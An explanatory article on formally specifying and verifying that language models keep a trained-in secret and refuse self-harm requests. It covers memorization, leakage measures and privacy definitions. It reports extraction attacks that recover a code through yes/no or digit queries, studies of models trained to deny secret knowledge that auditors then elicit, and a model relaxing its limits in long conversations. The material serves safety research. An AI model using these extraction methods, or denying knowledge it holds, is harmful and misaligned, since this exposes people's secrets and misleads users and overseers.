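# Formal verification of secrecy and refusal in large language models

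## Language models, specifications and what a proof covers

Formal verification establishes that a system meets an exactly stated requirement, either by proof or by a computation that covers every case. It developed through work on processors, compilers and operating systems. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are newer and harder to verify.

An operator might want a model never to reveal a six-digit alarm code that it saw during training, and to refuse every request for help with self-harm, however the request is worded. The operator can test both requirements by sending the model ten thousand prompts and may find no violations in the replies. A proof would also have to cover every prompt that wasn't sent, which requires a mathematical description of how the model produces text and an exact definition of a violation.

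### How a language model produces a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits, all from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A six-digit code may take two tokens in one model and six in another. The model is a very large formula. Its inputs are the text so far and the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. One run of the formula, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Nothing up to this point is random, so the same text and weights give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

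After each forward pass, the software that runs the model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another pass, until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. Two tests with identical input can therefore give different outputs. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) described this as a noticeable difference from the image classifiers that most neural network verification techniques then worked on.

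The operator can reshape the probabilities before the draw. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

If three candidate tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2. Truncated sampling removes the unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, a common version, keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9 at temperature 1, it keeps the first two tokens, rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, and sets the third to exactly zero. None of these settings is part of the weights, so a guarantee that leaves them out is incomplete. Whether a guarantee that a model "never" produces some output can be literally true also depends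 on these settings, because the softmax alone gives every token a probability above zero.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its steps. For a prompt *x* and a response of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose that the alarm code is 482913 and that the vocabulary has a token for every three-digit string. A reply consisting of the code alone then has three tokens: 482, 913 and the end marker. If 482 has probability 0.02, 913 has probability 0.6 after 482, and the end marker has probability 0.9 after both, the reply has probability 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0108, or about one in 93. (A model that had no information about the code and spread its probability evenly over the three-digit tokens would give 913 a probability of roughly 0.001 at the second step.) Calculating this product for one reply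 takes little computation. But the operator cares about the sum of such products over every reply that reveals the code, whatever the surrounding words, and that sum has far too many terms to write out.

### Specification, oracle and proof

A specification states exactly which behaviour counts as correct on which inputs. A first attempt for the alarm code might be that no response to a prompt of up to 1,000 tokens contains the string 482913. Applying a specification requires an oracle, which is a rule, program or classifier that decides whether a response violates it. Here the oracle is a one-line text search, which misses the code if it is written with a space in the middle. A text search can't identify violations for the self-harm request, so the oracle has to be either a written rule that people apply or a second model that scores responses. If it is a second model, any theorem about the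 first model only establishes which of its responses the second model flags.

Huang and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system meets its users' needs. A model could pass verification against the one-line text search and still reveal the code digit by digit to anyone who asked.

Proofs and tests also differ in logical form. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verification makes "for all" claims and testing makes "exists" claims. A failed test gives one bad response that anyone can inspect, while ten thousand passed tests show only that those ten thousand responses were good. A proof covers every input in the specification, but a reader must also trust the definitions, the mathematical description of the system, and the program that checked the argument. For this reason,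 Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved and what they proved them about.

A verification method is sound if every positive verdict and bound it gives is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Suppose a specification allows a disclosure probability of up to 0.05 on some prompt, and the true probability is 0.02. An upper bound of 0.03 from a sound method proves that the model meets the specification on that prompt. An upper bound of 0.4 from another sound method would also be true, but the operator could not tell from it whether the model violates the specification or the bound is too loose. Methods for neural networks are often sound but incomplete because loose bounds take much less computation than tight ones. A certificate is the result of a verification together with the assumptions under which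 it holds.

Checking the logic of a proof is now the easy part. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, which are languages for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this process for the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to roughly 17 million lines, too many for any human to digest. But a kernel confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Researchers gave a program that translates mathematics into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The program declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption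 is impossible, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, including the false claim. A theorem about a language model could be empty in the same way, for instance if its assumptions about the prompt ruled out every prompt a user can send.

A valid proof can also cover something other than secrecy or refusal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. The proof would be valid even if the reply contained the alarm code. The system works on a model with 400 billion weights, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds.

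### Safety properties

Both requirements forbid something, and requirements of this kind have a useful mathematical form. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced it informally in 1977: a safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, where a run that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs lie in the set. In a slightly simplified notation, *P* is a safety property if and only if

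for every run σ outside *P* there is a point *i* such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ is also outside *P*,

where σᵢ stands for the first *i* states of σ. So if a run goes wrong, it goes wrong at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. Practical Alloy's *Safety, liveness, and fairness* uses the name "bad prefix" for the stretch up to that point. The alarm code fits exactly. Once the last digit of 482913 is on the screen, no later sentence takes it back.

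Requirements that something good must eventually happen are called liveness properties. They can still be met after any finite beginning. "The reply eventually gives the number of a crisis line" is a liveness property because, however long the reply has run without the number, the number may still come. A proof of a safety property uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break, while a proof of a liveness property typically uses a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

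Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a good answer to the self-harm request, giving no help with the harm is the safety part, and pointing the person towards support is the liveness part. The distinction matters in practice because a model that returned an empty reply to every prompt would satisfy both of the operator's prohibitions. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. For example, a reply that reaches token 300 without the number has permanently violated the requirement "gives the crisis line within 300 tokens".

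Whether refusal is a safety property depends on the oracle. A classifier that scores complete replies may flag a text at fifty tokens and clear it at two hundred, once the context shows that the alarming sentence was part of a warning. If later text can always clear a flagged beginning in this way, refusal is not a safety property. One fix is to count a reply as a violation if the classifier flags any beginning of it. This standard is stricter, but it makes refusal a safety property again.

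The definition does not mention probability, but it simplifies the sum that was too long to write out. Every reply that starts with a bad prefix is a violation, and the probabilities of all replies sharing that prefix add up to the probability of the prefix itself. In the example, the replies that open with the code have a total probability of 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, which can be calculated without examining anything after the sixth digit.

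### What ordinary software has that weights lack

Verification of ordinary software advanced considerably in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states the property proved, which is that on any input under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации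 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions.

The work also found bugs that years of testing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A proof about all inputs has to cover this case, which fuzz testing would hardly ever reach. The number of possible inputs did not prevent verification, although there are far more files under 64 MB than prompts of a million tokens.

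The proofs were possible partly because a memory error has an exact definition. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that an application may write too much data into memory, so that the excess corrupts other data. Comparing addresses shows whether this has happened, and the same definition applies to all 123 libraries. "Help with self-harm" has no comparably exact definition, and two careful readers may disagree about what it covers.

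Each instruction in code also has a defined effect, and programs are divided into functions and loops, so a prover can establish a fact about one function and reuse it wherever the function appears. A language model's forward pass also consists of exactly defined operations, mostly multiplications and additions, but these are not divided by purpose. No programmer wrote a function that holds the alarm code or one that refuses dangerous requests. Training spread whatever does those jobs across the weights, without names, comments or intermediate requirements, so a prover has no obvious place to start.

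A separate Anthropic experiment on 21 known bugs, each a breach of some rule that the software should obey, shows how much a stated requirement helps. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), a Claude model that tried to argue informally that the code was correct found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the source, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. The experiment measured bug-finding, not proof. Source code gives a reader some evidence of what the programmer intended, but a table of weights gives very little.

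Some software allows a much stronger specification than "does not crash". Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal meets its specification, with 5.3 million lines of Lean for the machine instructions alone. An encryption protocol is a mathematical object, so its correct behaviour can be fully specified. Nobody has a full specification of the correct reply to every prompt, so the realistic targets for language models are narrow prohibitions, closer to "no memory error" than to "works as designed".

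Even Anthropic's software proofs apply only to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Claude had to patch some of the libraries first, and it could not prove some targets. The libraries may still have other bugs.

### Four choices

A comparable result for a language model requires defining, among other things, the set of inputs and the set of forbidden outputs. The inputs may be a single prompt, a list of prompts, every prompt that fits a template, or every prompt up to some length. The forbidden outputs may be one exact string, a family of variants, or whatever a classifier flags.

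The third choice is which object to analyze. It can be the whole network with its sampling settings, one part of the network, a smaller mathematical object that stands in for it, or the deployed service with its filters. A stand-in makes the proof easier, but someone must still show that it agrees with the real model. Tolmach and Klaus report poor agreement in a similar task with ordinary software. When frontier AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems, the descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the actual code.

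The last part of a specification is the strength of the guarantee. The strongest guarantee rules out every violating response. A weaker one caps the probability of a violation, and an even weaker one estimates that probability from samples, with a stated chance that the estimate is wrong. The claim "The model never reveals the code" leaves most of the specification unstated. The following claim is much narrower, and someone could try to prove it: "For each of these 500 prompts, at temperature 1 and without truncation, the probability that the network with these weights prints 482913 within its first 100 tokens is below one in a million."

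## Stating that a model never reveals a secret in its weights

To prove that a model keeps the alarm code 482913 secret, the operator first has to define secrecy. The simplest definition is that no reply to any prompt contains the code.

### "The code never appears in the output"

Untruncated sampling can produce any string of digits, so no model meets this definition, not even one trained before anyone chose the code. If a user asks for a random six-digit code and the model gives every code equal probability, it will reply 482913 once in a million times on average.

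Truncated sampling can reduce that probability to exactly zero, but the code's absence from the replies can then reveal it. Suppose a model answers each repeat of a request with one six-digit code, chosen uniformly at random from all codes except 482913. After 20 million replies, 482913 would almost certainly be the only code that had never appeared, so anyone who tallied the replies could identify it.

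Copying also breaks the definition. A user who types 482913 and asks the model to repeat it will get it back, whatever the model learned in training. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, to repeat 3,000 texts from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It repeated both kinds at the same rate. Excluding prompts that contain the code doesn't help much, because a user can type 482912 and ask for the next number.

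Even where the definition makes sense, the usual test for it can give the wrong answer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes the standard test in research and model release reports. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training text, takes the most likely token at every step, and checks whether the result matches the original exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) has an example where this procedure goes wrong. The most likely path departs from the training text, but ordinary random sampling reproduces the text with probability 16.2%. A better measure is the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* independent attempts,

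1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance on each attempt. With *p* = 0.162 and ten attempts, it is 83%.

### Replies that disclose the code without containing it

The operator could extend the text search to codes written in words, backwards or one digit at a time, but no list of such variants would catch a code revealed through answers to yes/no questions. If the model truthfully answers whether the code is below 500,000, that rules out half of the million possible codes. Each further answer can halve the remainder, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty answers are enough to identify any code.

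One answer reveals much less than the whole code, so a definition needs some measure of partial disclosure. The natural candidate is the average number of bits that an observer learns, out of about 19.9 for a random six-digit code. But *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) reports an objection by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith that an average over many uses is the wrong measure when the attacker sees only one output or a few. Suppose service A always prints the first digit of the code, while service B prints the whole code if it ends in zero and otherwise prints nothing. A discloses more bits on average (3.3, compared with 2.1 for B), but an attacker with one guess succeeds against A only once in 100,000 times and against B once in ten.

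Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much an output improves the best single guess. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the output raises the chance of guessing correctly, which is 3.3 bits for A and 16.6 for B. It also gives a sensible value for a program that only checks passwords. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, compare such a program with one that prints the password. With four equally likely passwords, the first program leaks one bit and the second leaks two.

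Models can also disclose a secret through replies that have nothing to do with it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put a random number into the prompts of eight commercial models and instructed them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then trained a small decoder to guess the number from the models' replies to unrelated tasks. From Claude Opus 4.6's replies, the decoder recovered 82% of four-digit numbers in full, compared with one in 10,000 by chance. For eight-digit numbers, its best result was on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it got 41% of digits correct, compared with 10% by chance. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no leakage above chance for numbers of four or more digits.

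Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, in which a model that has to protect a value systematically avoids it, much like the model that gave every code but one. Across the eight models, the strength of this avoidance had a rank correlation of 0.95 with leakage. A judge that only checks the text for mentions of the secret can't detect the avoidance. In a second experiment, on personal facts in a user's stored memories, the trained decoder scored 0.319 above chance on the researchers' scale, while a language model acting as judge scored 0.058 above chance.

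These secrets were in the prompt rather than the weights, and the decoder had to know how many digits to expect, so the figures don't apply to the alarm code. But nothing obvious would prevent the same kind of leak if training had taught a model to avoid 482913 in particular.

The experiment also provides a definition of leakage that covers partial disclosure. An attacker sends a fixed number of prompts, reads the replies, and then guesses the answer to a yes/no question about the secret. The model leaks if the attacker does better than chance. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) applies a similar idea to harmful knowledge and bounds how much more confident an observer can become in a forbidden conclusion over *k* interactions. Both definitions depend on what the observer could have concluded without the model, which an evaluator cannot determine from the replies alone.

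### Noninterference

Computer security has had a definition of this comparative kind since 1982. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, traces it to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, who named it noninterference. In the form that Yasuoka and Terauchi use, a program *M* with a secret input and a public input is noninterferent if

*M*(*h*, ℓ) = *M*(*h*′, ℓ)

for all secrets *h* and *h*′ and every public input ℓ. In other words, changing the secret never changes the output.

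The alarm code entered through the training data, not as an input to the running model, so *M* has to include training. The secret input is then the code in the training record, and the public input is everything else, including the prompt. To apply the definition, one would train one model on a record with 482913 and another on the same record with, say, 770526, then send both the same prompt. Because sampling is random, each reply must have the same probability under both models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states a probabilistic version of the definition for programs that call language models. It attaches labels such as "secret" to terms in the program, so it suits a code in a prompt but not one that training has spread across the weights.

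Noninterference is not a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider, because no single run can violate it. Suppose a user asks whether the first digit of the code is 7 and the model replies "no". The reply is correct for the code 482913, but a model that answered "no" to everything would give it too. Showing a violation requires asking the same question of a second model that differs only in its code. If that model replies "yes", the answer depends on the code. Requirements on sets of runs are called hyperproperties, and noninterference belongs to a class of them called 2-safety, where two finite runs are always enough to show a violation. A verifier can therefore combine two copies of a program into one program and prove an ordinary safety property of the combination, that the two outputs never differ.

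Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs of noninterference for substantial systems. Barthe lists the seL4 operating system kernel and a model of the SAFE processor architecture, among others. Many of these proofs work one step at a time, showing that if an attacker can't distinguish two states of the system, the attacker can't distinguish the states that follow either. For a language model, the step would be a forward pass. If two models give the same next-token probabilities after every possible text, the product formula implies that each complete reply has the same probability under both models.

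Exact equality is too strict for a model that learns anything from the record, because changing one training record shifts many weights slightly and so changes some probability, if only slightly. Even a password checker violates noninterference, since its answer to a guess depends on the password. A usable definition has to allow small differences, which makes verification harder. Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that the claim "this program leaks no more than that one" is not a *k*-safety property for any *k*, under min-entropy or the other standard measures. No fixed number of runs is always enough to refute such a claim, so the method of combining copies doesn't carry over.

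### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a way to allow small differences. They wanted to limit how closely a model's output could follow a copyrighted work in its training data. Their definition compares the model *p* with a "safe" model whose training had no access to the work. For the alarm code, the safe model is a secret-free reference model, for instance one that the operator trains on the same data with the code masked. The model is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x* and every reply *y*,

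*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(*y* | *x*).

Adding up this inequality over all replies that reveal the code gives the same bound for the event *E* that the code is revealed:

*p*(*E* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(*E* | *x*).

Comparing the model with a reference model fixes both failures of the simplest definition. A lucky guess doesn't count against the model, since the reference model makes lucky guesses too. Repeating a code on request doesn't count either, because both models do it. Vyas and colleagues discuss this case and compare it to pasting a copyrighted text into a word processor.

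In the earlier example, replies opening with 482913 had a total probability of 0.012 on one prompt. If the reference model produces such replies with probability one in a million, the ratio is 12,000, so the model can't be *k*-near access-free for any *k* below about 13.6. A single prompt can refute a claimed value of *k*, but proving the claim requires a bound over all prompts and replies.

Suppose instead that someone has proved *k* = 3. The probability of a disclosure on each query is then at most 2³ times one in a million, or eight in a million. If the queries are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the following chances of at least one disclosure.

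| Number of queries | Guessing alone (1 in a million) | Largest chance under the bound (8 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.97% |

A factor of eight is modest for one query, but over 100,000 queries it can make an unlikely event more likely than not. The values in the guessing column are also uncomfortably high because the code is short. Still, an attacker who receives 100,000 different six-digit codes doesn't know which one opens the door, so printing the code only helps an attacker who can recognize it, perhaps by trying candidates at the keypad.

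A much more serious weakness is that an attacker can combine replies that don't contain the code. Suppose a model correctly gives any one of the code's twenty binary digits on request, while the reference model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. The right answer has probability 1 under the model and 0.5 under the reference, so the ratio never exceeds 2 and *k* is 1 for these prompts. The attacker can still recover the whole code in twenty queries. A smaller *k* only slows the attacker down. With *k* = 0.1, the model can give the right digit 53.6% of the time. An attacker who asks for each digit about 2,100 times and takes the majority answer has a 99% chance of recovering all twenty, using about 42,000 queries in total.

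Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that for any *k* above zero, there is a *k*-near access-free model from which a user can reconstruct the entire training set with probability above 0.99. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data and 1/*k*. Cohen's own definition covers the user's whole interaction with the model. A training method is acceptable if every user who would copy a work with probability at most β using a model trained without it copies the work with probability at most κ using the real model. For the alarm code, the equivalent of copying is an attacker naming the right code at the end of the conversation.

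Vyas and colleagues designed their definition for copyright, not secrecy. They note that a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright but could be a serious breach of privacy. Three bits are a negligible part of a novel but about 15% of the information in a six-digit code.

### Differential privacy and confidentiality

Differential privacy is an older definition that places the limit on the trained model itself, before anyone has sent a prompt. Let *T* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two datasets that differ in at most one record. In the version that Vyas and colleagues give, *T* is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every model *p* that training could produce,

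e^(−ε) × Pr[*T*(*D*′) = *p*] ≤ Pr[*T*(*D*) = *p*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*T*(*D*′) = *p*].

With a small ε, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not the data includes the record. Anything an attacker does later, including sending a million queries or inspecting the weights, starts from the model, so the record can raise the attacker's chance of success by at most the same factor, e^ε. When ε is 2.08, this factor is 8. If the code is random and occurs in one record, and nothing else in the data points to it, an attacker's single guess is right with probability at most eight in a million. The model that answers questions about binary digits would fail this test because its weights determine the code.

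Applied to a single secret, the definition protects more than the operator needs. It hides whether a record was in the data at all and treats every record alike, whether it contains a code or a weather report. Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, narrowed it to what they call confidentiality. They compare training on the data *D* with training on *D*′, in which a mask replaces the secret and everything else stays the same. For every set *S* of possible models,

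Pr[*T*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*T*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ.

An attacker may learn that somebody has an alarm code, but learns little about which code it is. If the operator finds and masks every copy before training, ε and δ are both zero.

The additional term δ can matter a lot for a short secret. Averaged over all million codes, an attacker with the masked model can guess the right one with probability at most one in a million, because the probabilities of the attacker's guesses sum to one. With the real model, the limit becomes e^ε in a million, plus δ. If ε is 2.08 and δ is one in 100,000, the limit is 18 in a million, 10 of which come from δ.

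The factor of 8 applies once for each record that contains the code, so five copies raise the bound to 8⁵ in a million, or 3.3%. Zhao and colleagues define a group version of the guarantee for repeated secrets and for cases where one secret reveals another. They also define a version for random secrets, in which the operator chooses the code's distribution to describe what the attacker already believes. If the code is somebody's birthday, the chance of guessing it from the reference model may be far higher than one in a million, and every bound relative to that model rises in proportion.

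Masking the digits may also fail to produce a model without the secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompts. The model learned the word from the hints in its training examples. Similarly, a search for 482913 would miss a record that gives the alarm code as the year of a certain battle followed by a house number.

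Differential privacy and confidentiality also describe training procedures, not finished models, because the same weights could come from a procedure with a strong guarantee or from one with none. An operator who controls training can obtain a bound by adding calibrated noise, but someone who receives only the weights cannot calculate ε from them. That person can more realistically aim to bound the model's outputs.

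### Knowing, being able to say and saying

A model may hold information about a secret and be able to reveal it to someone who asks in the right way, yet never reveal it in ordinary use. Differential privacy limits how much information about the secret gets into the weights. A bound on whole interactions limits what an attacker can extract. A cap on the probability of revealing the secret in response to a list of ordinary prompts limits only what ordinary users will see. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found large gaps between what models hold, what attackers can extract and what ordinary users see.

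Cooper and colleagues compared how much of a book a model had memorized with how much of it repeated queries could extract. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 50-token passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens. They repeated this with a newer book by the same author that the model could not have seen. After removing quotations from older sources, they used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for memorization. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that 100,000 queries would have at least a 95% chance of producing. A passage at the threshold, with a probability of about 10⁻²¹, would need 3 × 10²¹ queries for the same chance, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

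The gap between these two levels is much smaller for a six-digit code. If training raised the code's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, about 3,000 attempts would produce it with 95% probability. Memorization of a short text is also harder to establish. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, it reproduced 7.54% of 10-token continuations from its training data and an estimated 1.84% from comparable articles written after training. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore just predictable text. For a random code, the other 999,999 codes can serve as the comparison.

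Exposure, a measure of memorization, uses exactly this comparison. The tester ranks all possible codes by the probability that the model gives them, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code).

Among a million codes, exposure is about zero if the true code ranks last and 19.9 if it ranks first. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) measured exposure for four-digit codes, where the maximum is 13.29, in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions and planted 64 made-up customers, each with a code that the model had to include in its answer. In one version the question also showed the code, and in the other the code was blanked out. They then hid the code and tested whether the model could recall it.

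When the question showed the code, the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions, but with the code blanked out, the median reached the maximum within 16. The model trained with the code visible had learned to copy it from the question, and when the researchers substituted a different code, it copied that one every time. So an alarm code that a user typed and the assistant repeated in the same training conversation may leave little trace, while one that only the assistant stated may be easy to recall. The first case still calls for caution, because *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuned models became more confident in predicting personal data that had appeared only in the inputs.

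Developers often plant such codes, known as canaries, to estimate how well a model protects real secrets. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the estimates depend heavily on how the codes are planted. In the banking task, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every planted code appeared four times, and of 13.29 when other planted codes appeared more often. Low exposure for a canary is therefore weak evidence about the alarm code. Even the highest exposure doesn't mean the model will print the code, because exposure describes a rank, not a probability.

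How much memorized text a model produces when nobody tries to extract it has to be measured separately. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) searched the complete training data of three open models for the text they produced. When the prompt was the beginning of a training document, the longest stretch that a reply shared with the data averaged 25 to 32 tokens. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the average fell to between 13 and 18 tokens, and many matches of that length are common phrases. But with no prompt, or a single common word, the models reproduced at least as much training text as with the document beginnings in three of four combinations of model and dataset. Most of it was licences, code and templates that occurred many times in the data. A test that used only natural-looking prompts would have missed this. An alarm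 code in a single private record is a very different case from a licence text, but an alarm code in an email footer repeated across thousands of messages is a similar one.

Commercial models with safety training can still produce long memorized texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim passages from several such models and, in a few cases, entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

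### Knowledge that a model was trained to hide

Developers could also have trained a model not to disclose the alarm code. To study this kind of secrecy, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of models and trained them all to deny or withhold what they knew. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third adapted its answers to the user's gender, which it had inferred during training. On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as models that had it in the prompt, which confirmed that they had the knowledge.

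A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret, knowing what kind of secret to look for. When the secret-keeping model refused a direct question, the auditor learned nothing useful from the reply. With the best techniques, which used only the model's input and output text, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender (where chance was 50%). The secret word was much harder to obtain from direct questions, and most techniques had little effect. These were small, artificial cases, with secrets from a single round of training, so the success rates are weak evidence about a commercial model, but they do show that refusal is not evidence that a secret is absent.

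The researchers also looked inside the models, using a technique that converts the numbers at an intermediate stage of a forward pass into the tokens that would be most likely if the calculation stopped there. In some cases these tokens pointed to the user's gender while the model was writing that it had no such information. Giving the tokens to the auditor raised its success rate in most settings, but less than the best text-based techniques did. A model can refuse without using the secret in that calculation, so finding no trace of 482913 during a refusal doesn't show that the code is missing from the weights.

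## Stating that a model refuses self-harm requests

The requirement that a model refuse every request for help with self-harm is harder to state exactly than the secrecy requirement, which could refer to a fixed string, 482913. People can ask for such help in countless ways, and many different replies could do harm. An exact version has to define the conversations it applies to and the replies that violate it. It also has to describe a good reply, because a person in danger needs more than a reply that omits instructions.

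### Which prompts count

The simplest way to define the input set is with a list of words, but the list will miss some self-harm requests and include harmless ones. A person in distress may use a euphemism or write in a language that the list doesn't cover. A student writing about a poet's suicide will use several of the listed words, as will a novelist or a nurse who asks which warning signs to look for.

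A longer list can't separate the hardest cases, because a nurse and a person at risk can type the same sentence. The model then receives the same input and computes the same probabilities, so no model could reliably refuse one and answer the other. Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response isn't always clear.

The operator can list prompts instead of defining a self-harm request. Experts label some prompts as harmful, and the specification covers only those. Anthropic tests its models on such lists, with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages.

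Another option is to drop the input set and require that no reply to any prompt encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it. This removes any ambiguity about which prompts are covered, but the definition of a bad reply then has to handle every ambiguous case. The definition also has to depend on the prompt, because "Yes, that sounds like the right decision" is harmless after a question about changing jobs but dangerous after someone has disclosed a plan to harm themselves.

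### Intent that emerges over several turns

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the whole conversation can. A specification therefore has to cover the transcript, meaning everything the user and model have written so far.

Users can also choose each message based on earlier replies, and the number of such strategies grows very quickly. If the user always has two possible messages and the model two possible replies, five rounds allow about two billion strategies (2³¹) but only 1,024 complete transcripts. A requirement on transcripts is enough to cover every strategy. If, after every possible transcript, the next reply is a violation with probability at most *p*, then no strategy can produce a violation within *n* replies with probability above 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and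 twenty replies, this limit is about 2%.

A workable rule judges each reply on the transcript up to that point. If a user first reveals a plan in the fourth message, it makes little sense to count the first three replies as violations. However, a model can pass under this rule and still give dangerous information before the intent becomes clear, and the user keeps that information. Anthropic's reviewers saw a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. In some long conversations it helped before it had established what the user wanted, and in others it relaxed a limit it had already set.

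A specification that covers a single conversation may still be too narrow. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. Two users could therefore send identical messages and get different replies, so a guarantee about the deployed service would have to treat the stored signs as part of the input.

### What a reply must not contain

The prohibition on instructions and encouragement is a safety property only if no later text can make a flagged beginning acceptable. The verification method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful texts so that every continuation of a harmful text is also harmful. Its oracle, which judges whether a text is harmful, can be a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies its oracle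 only to complete responses and doesn't need this condition.

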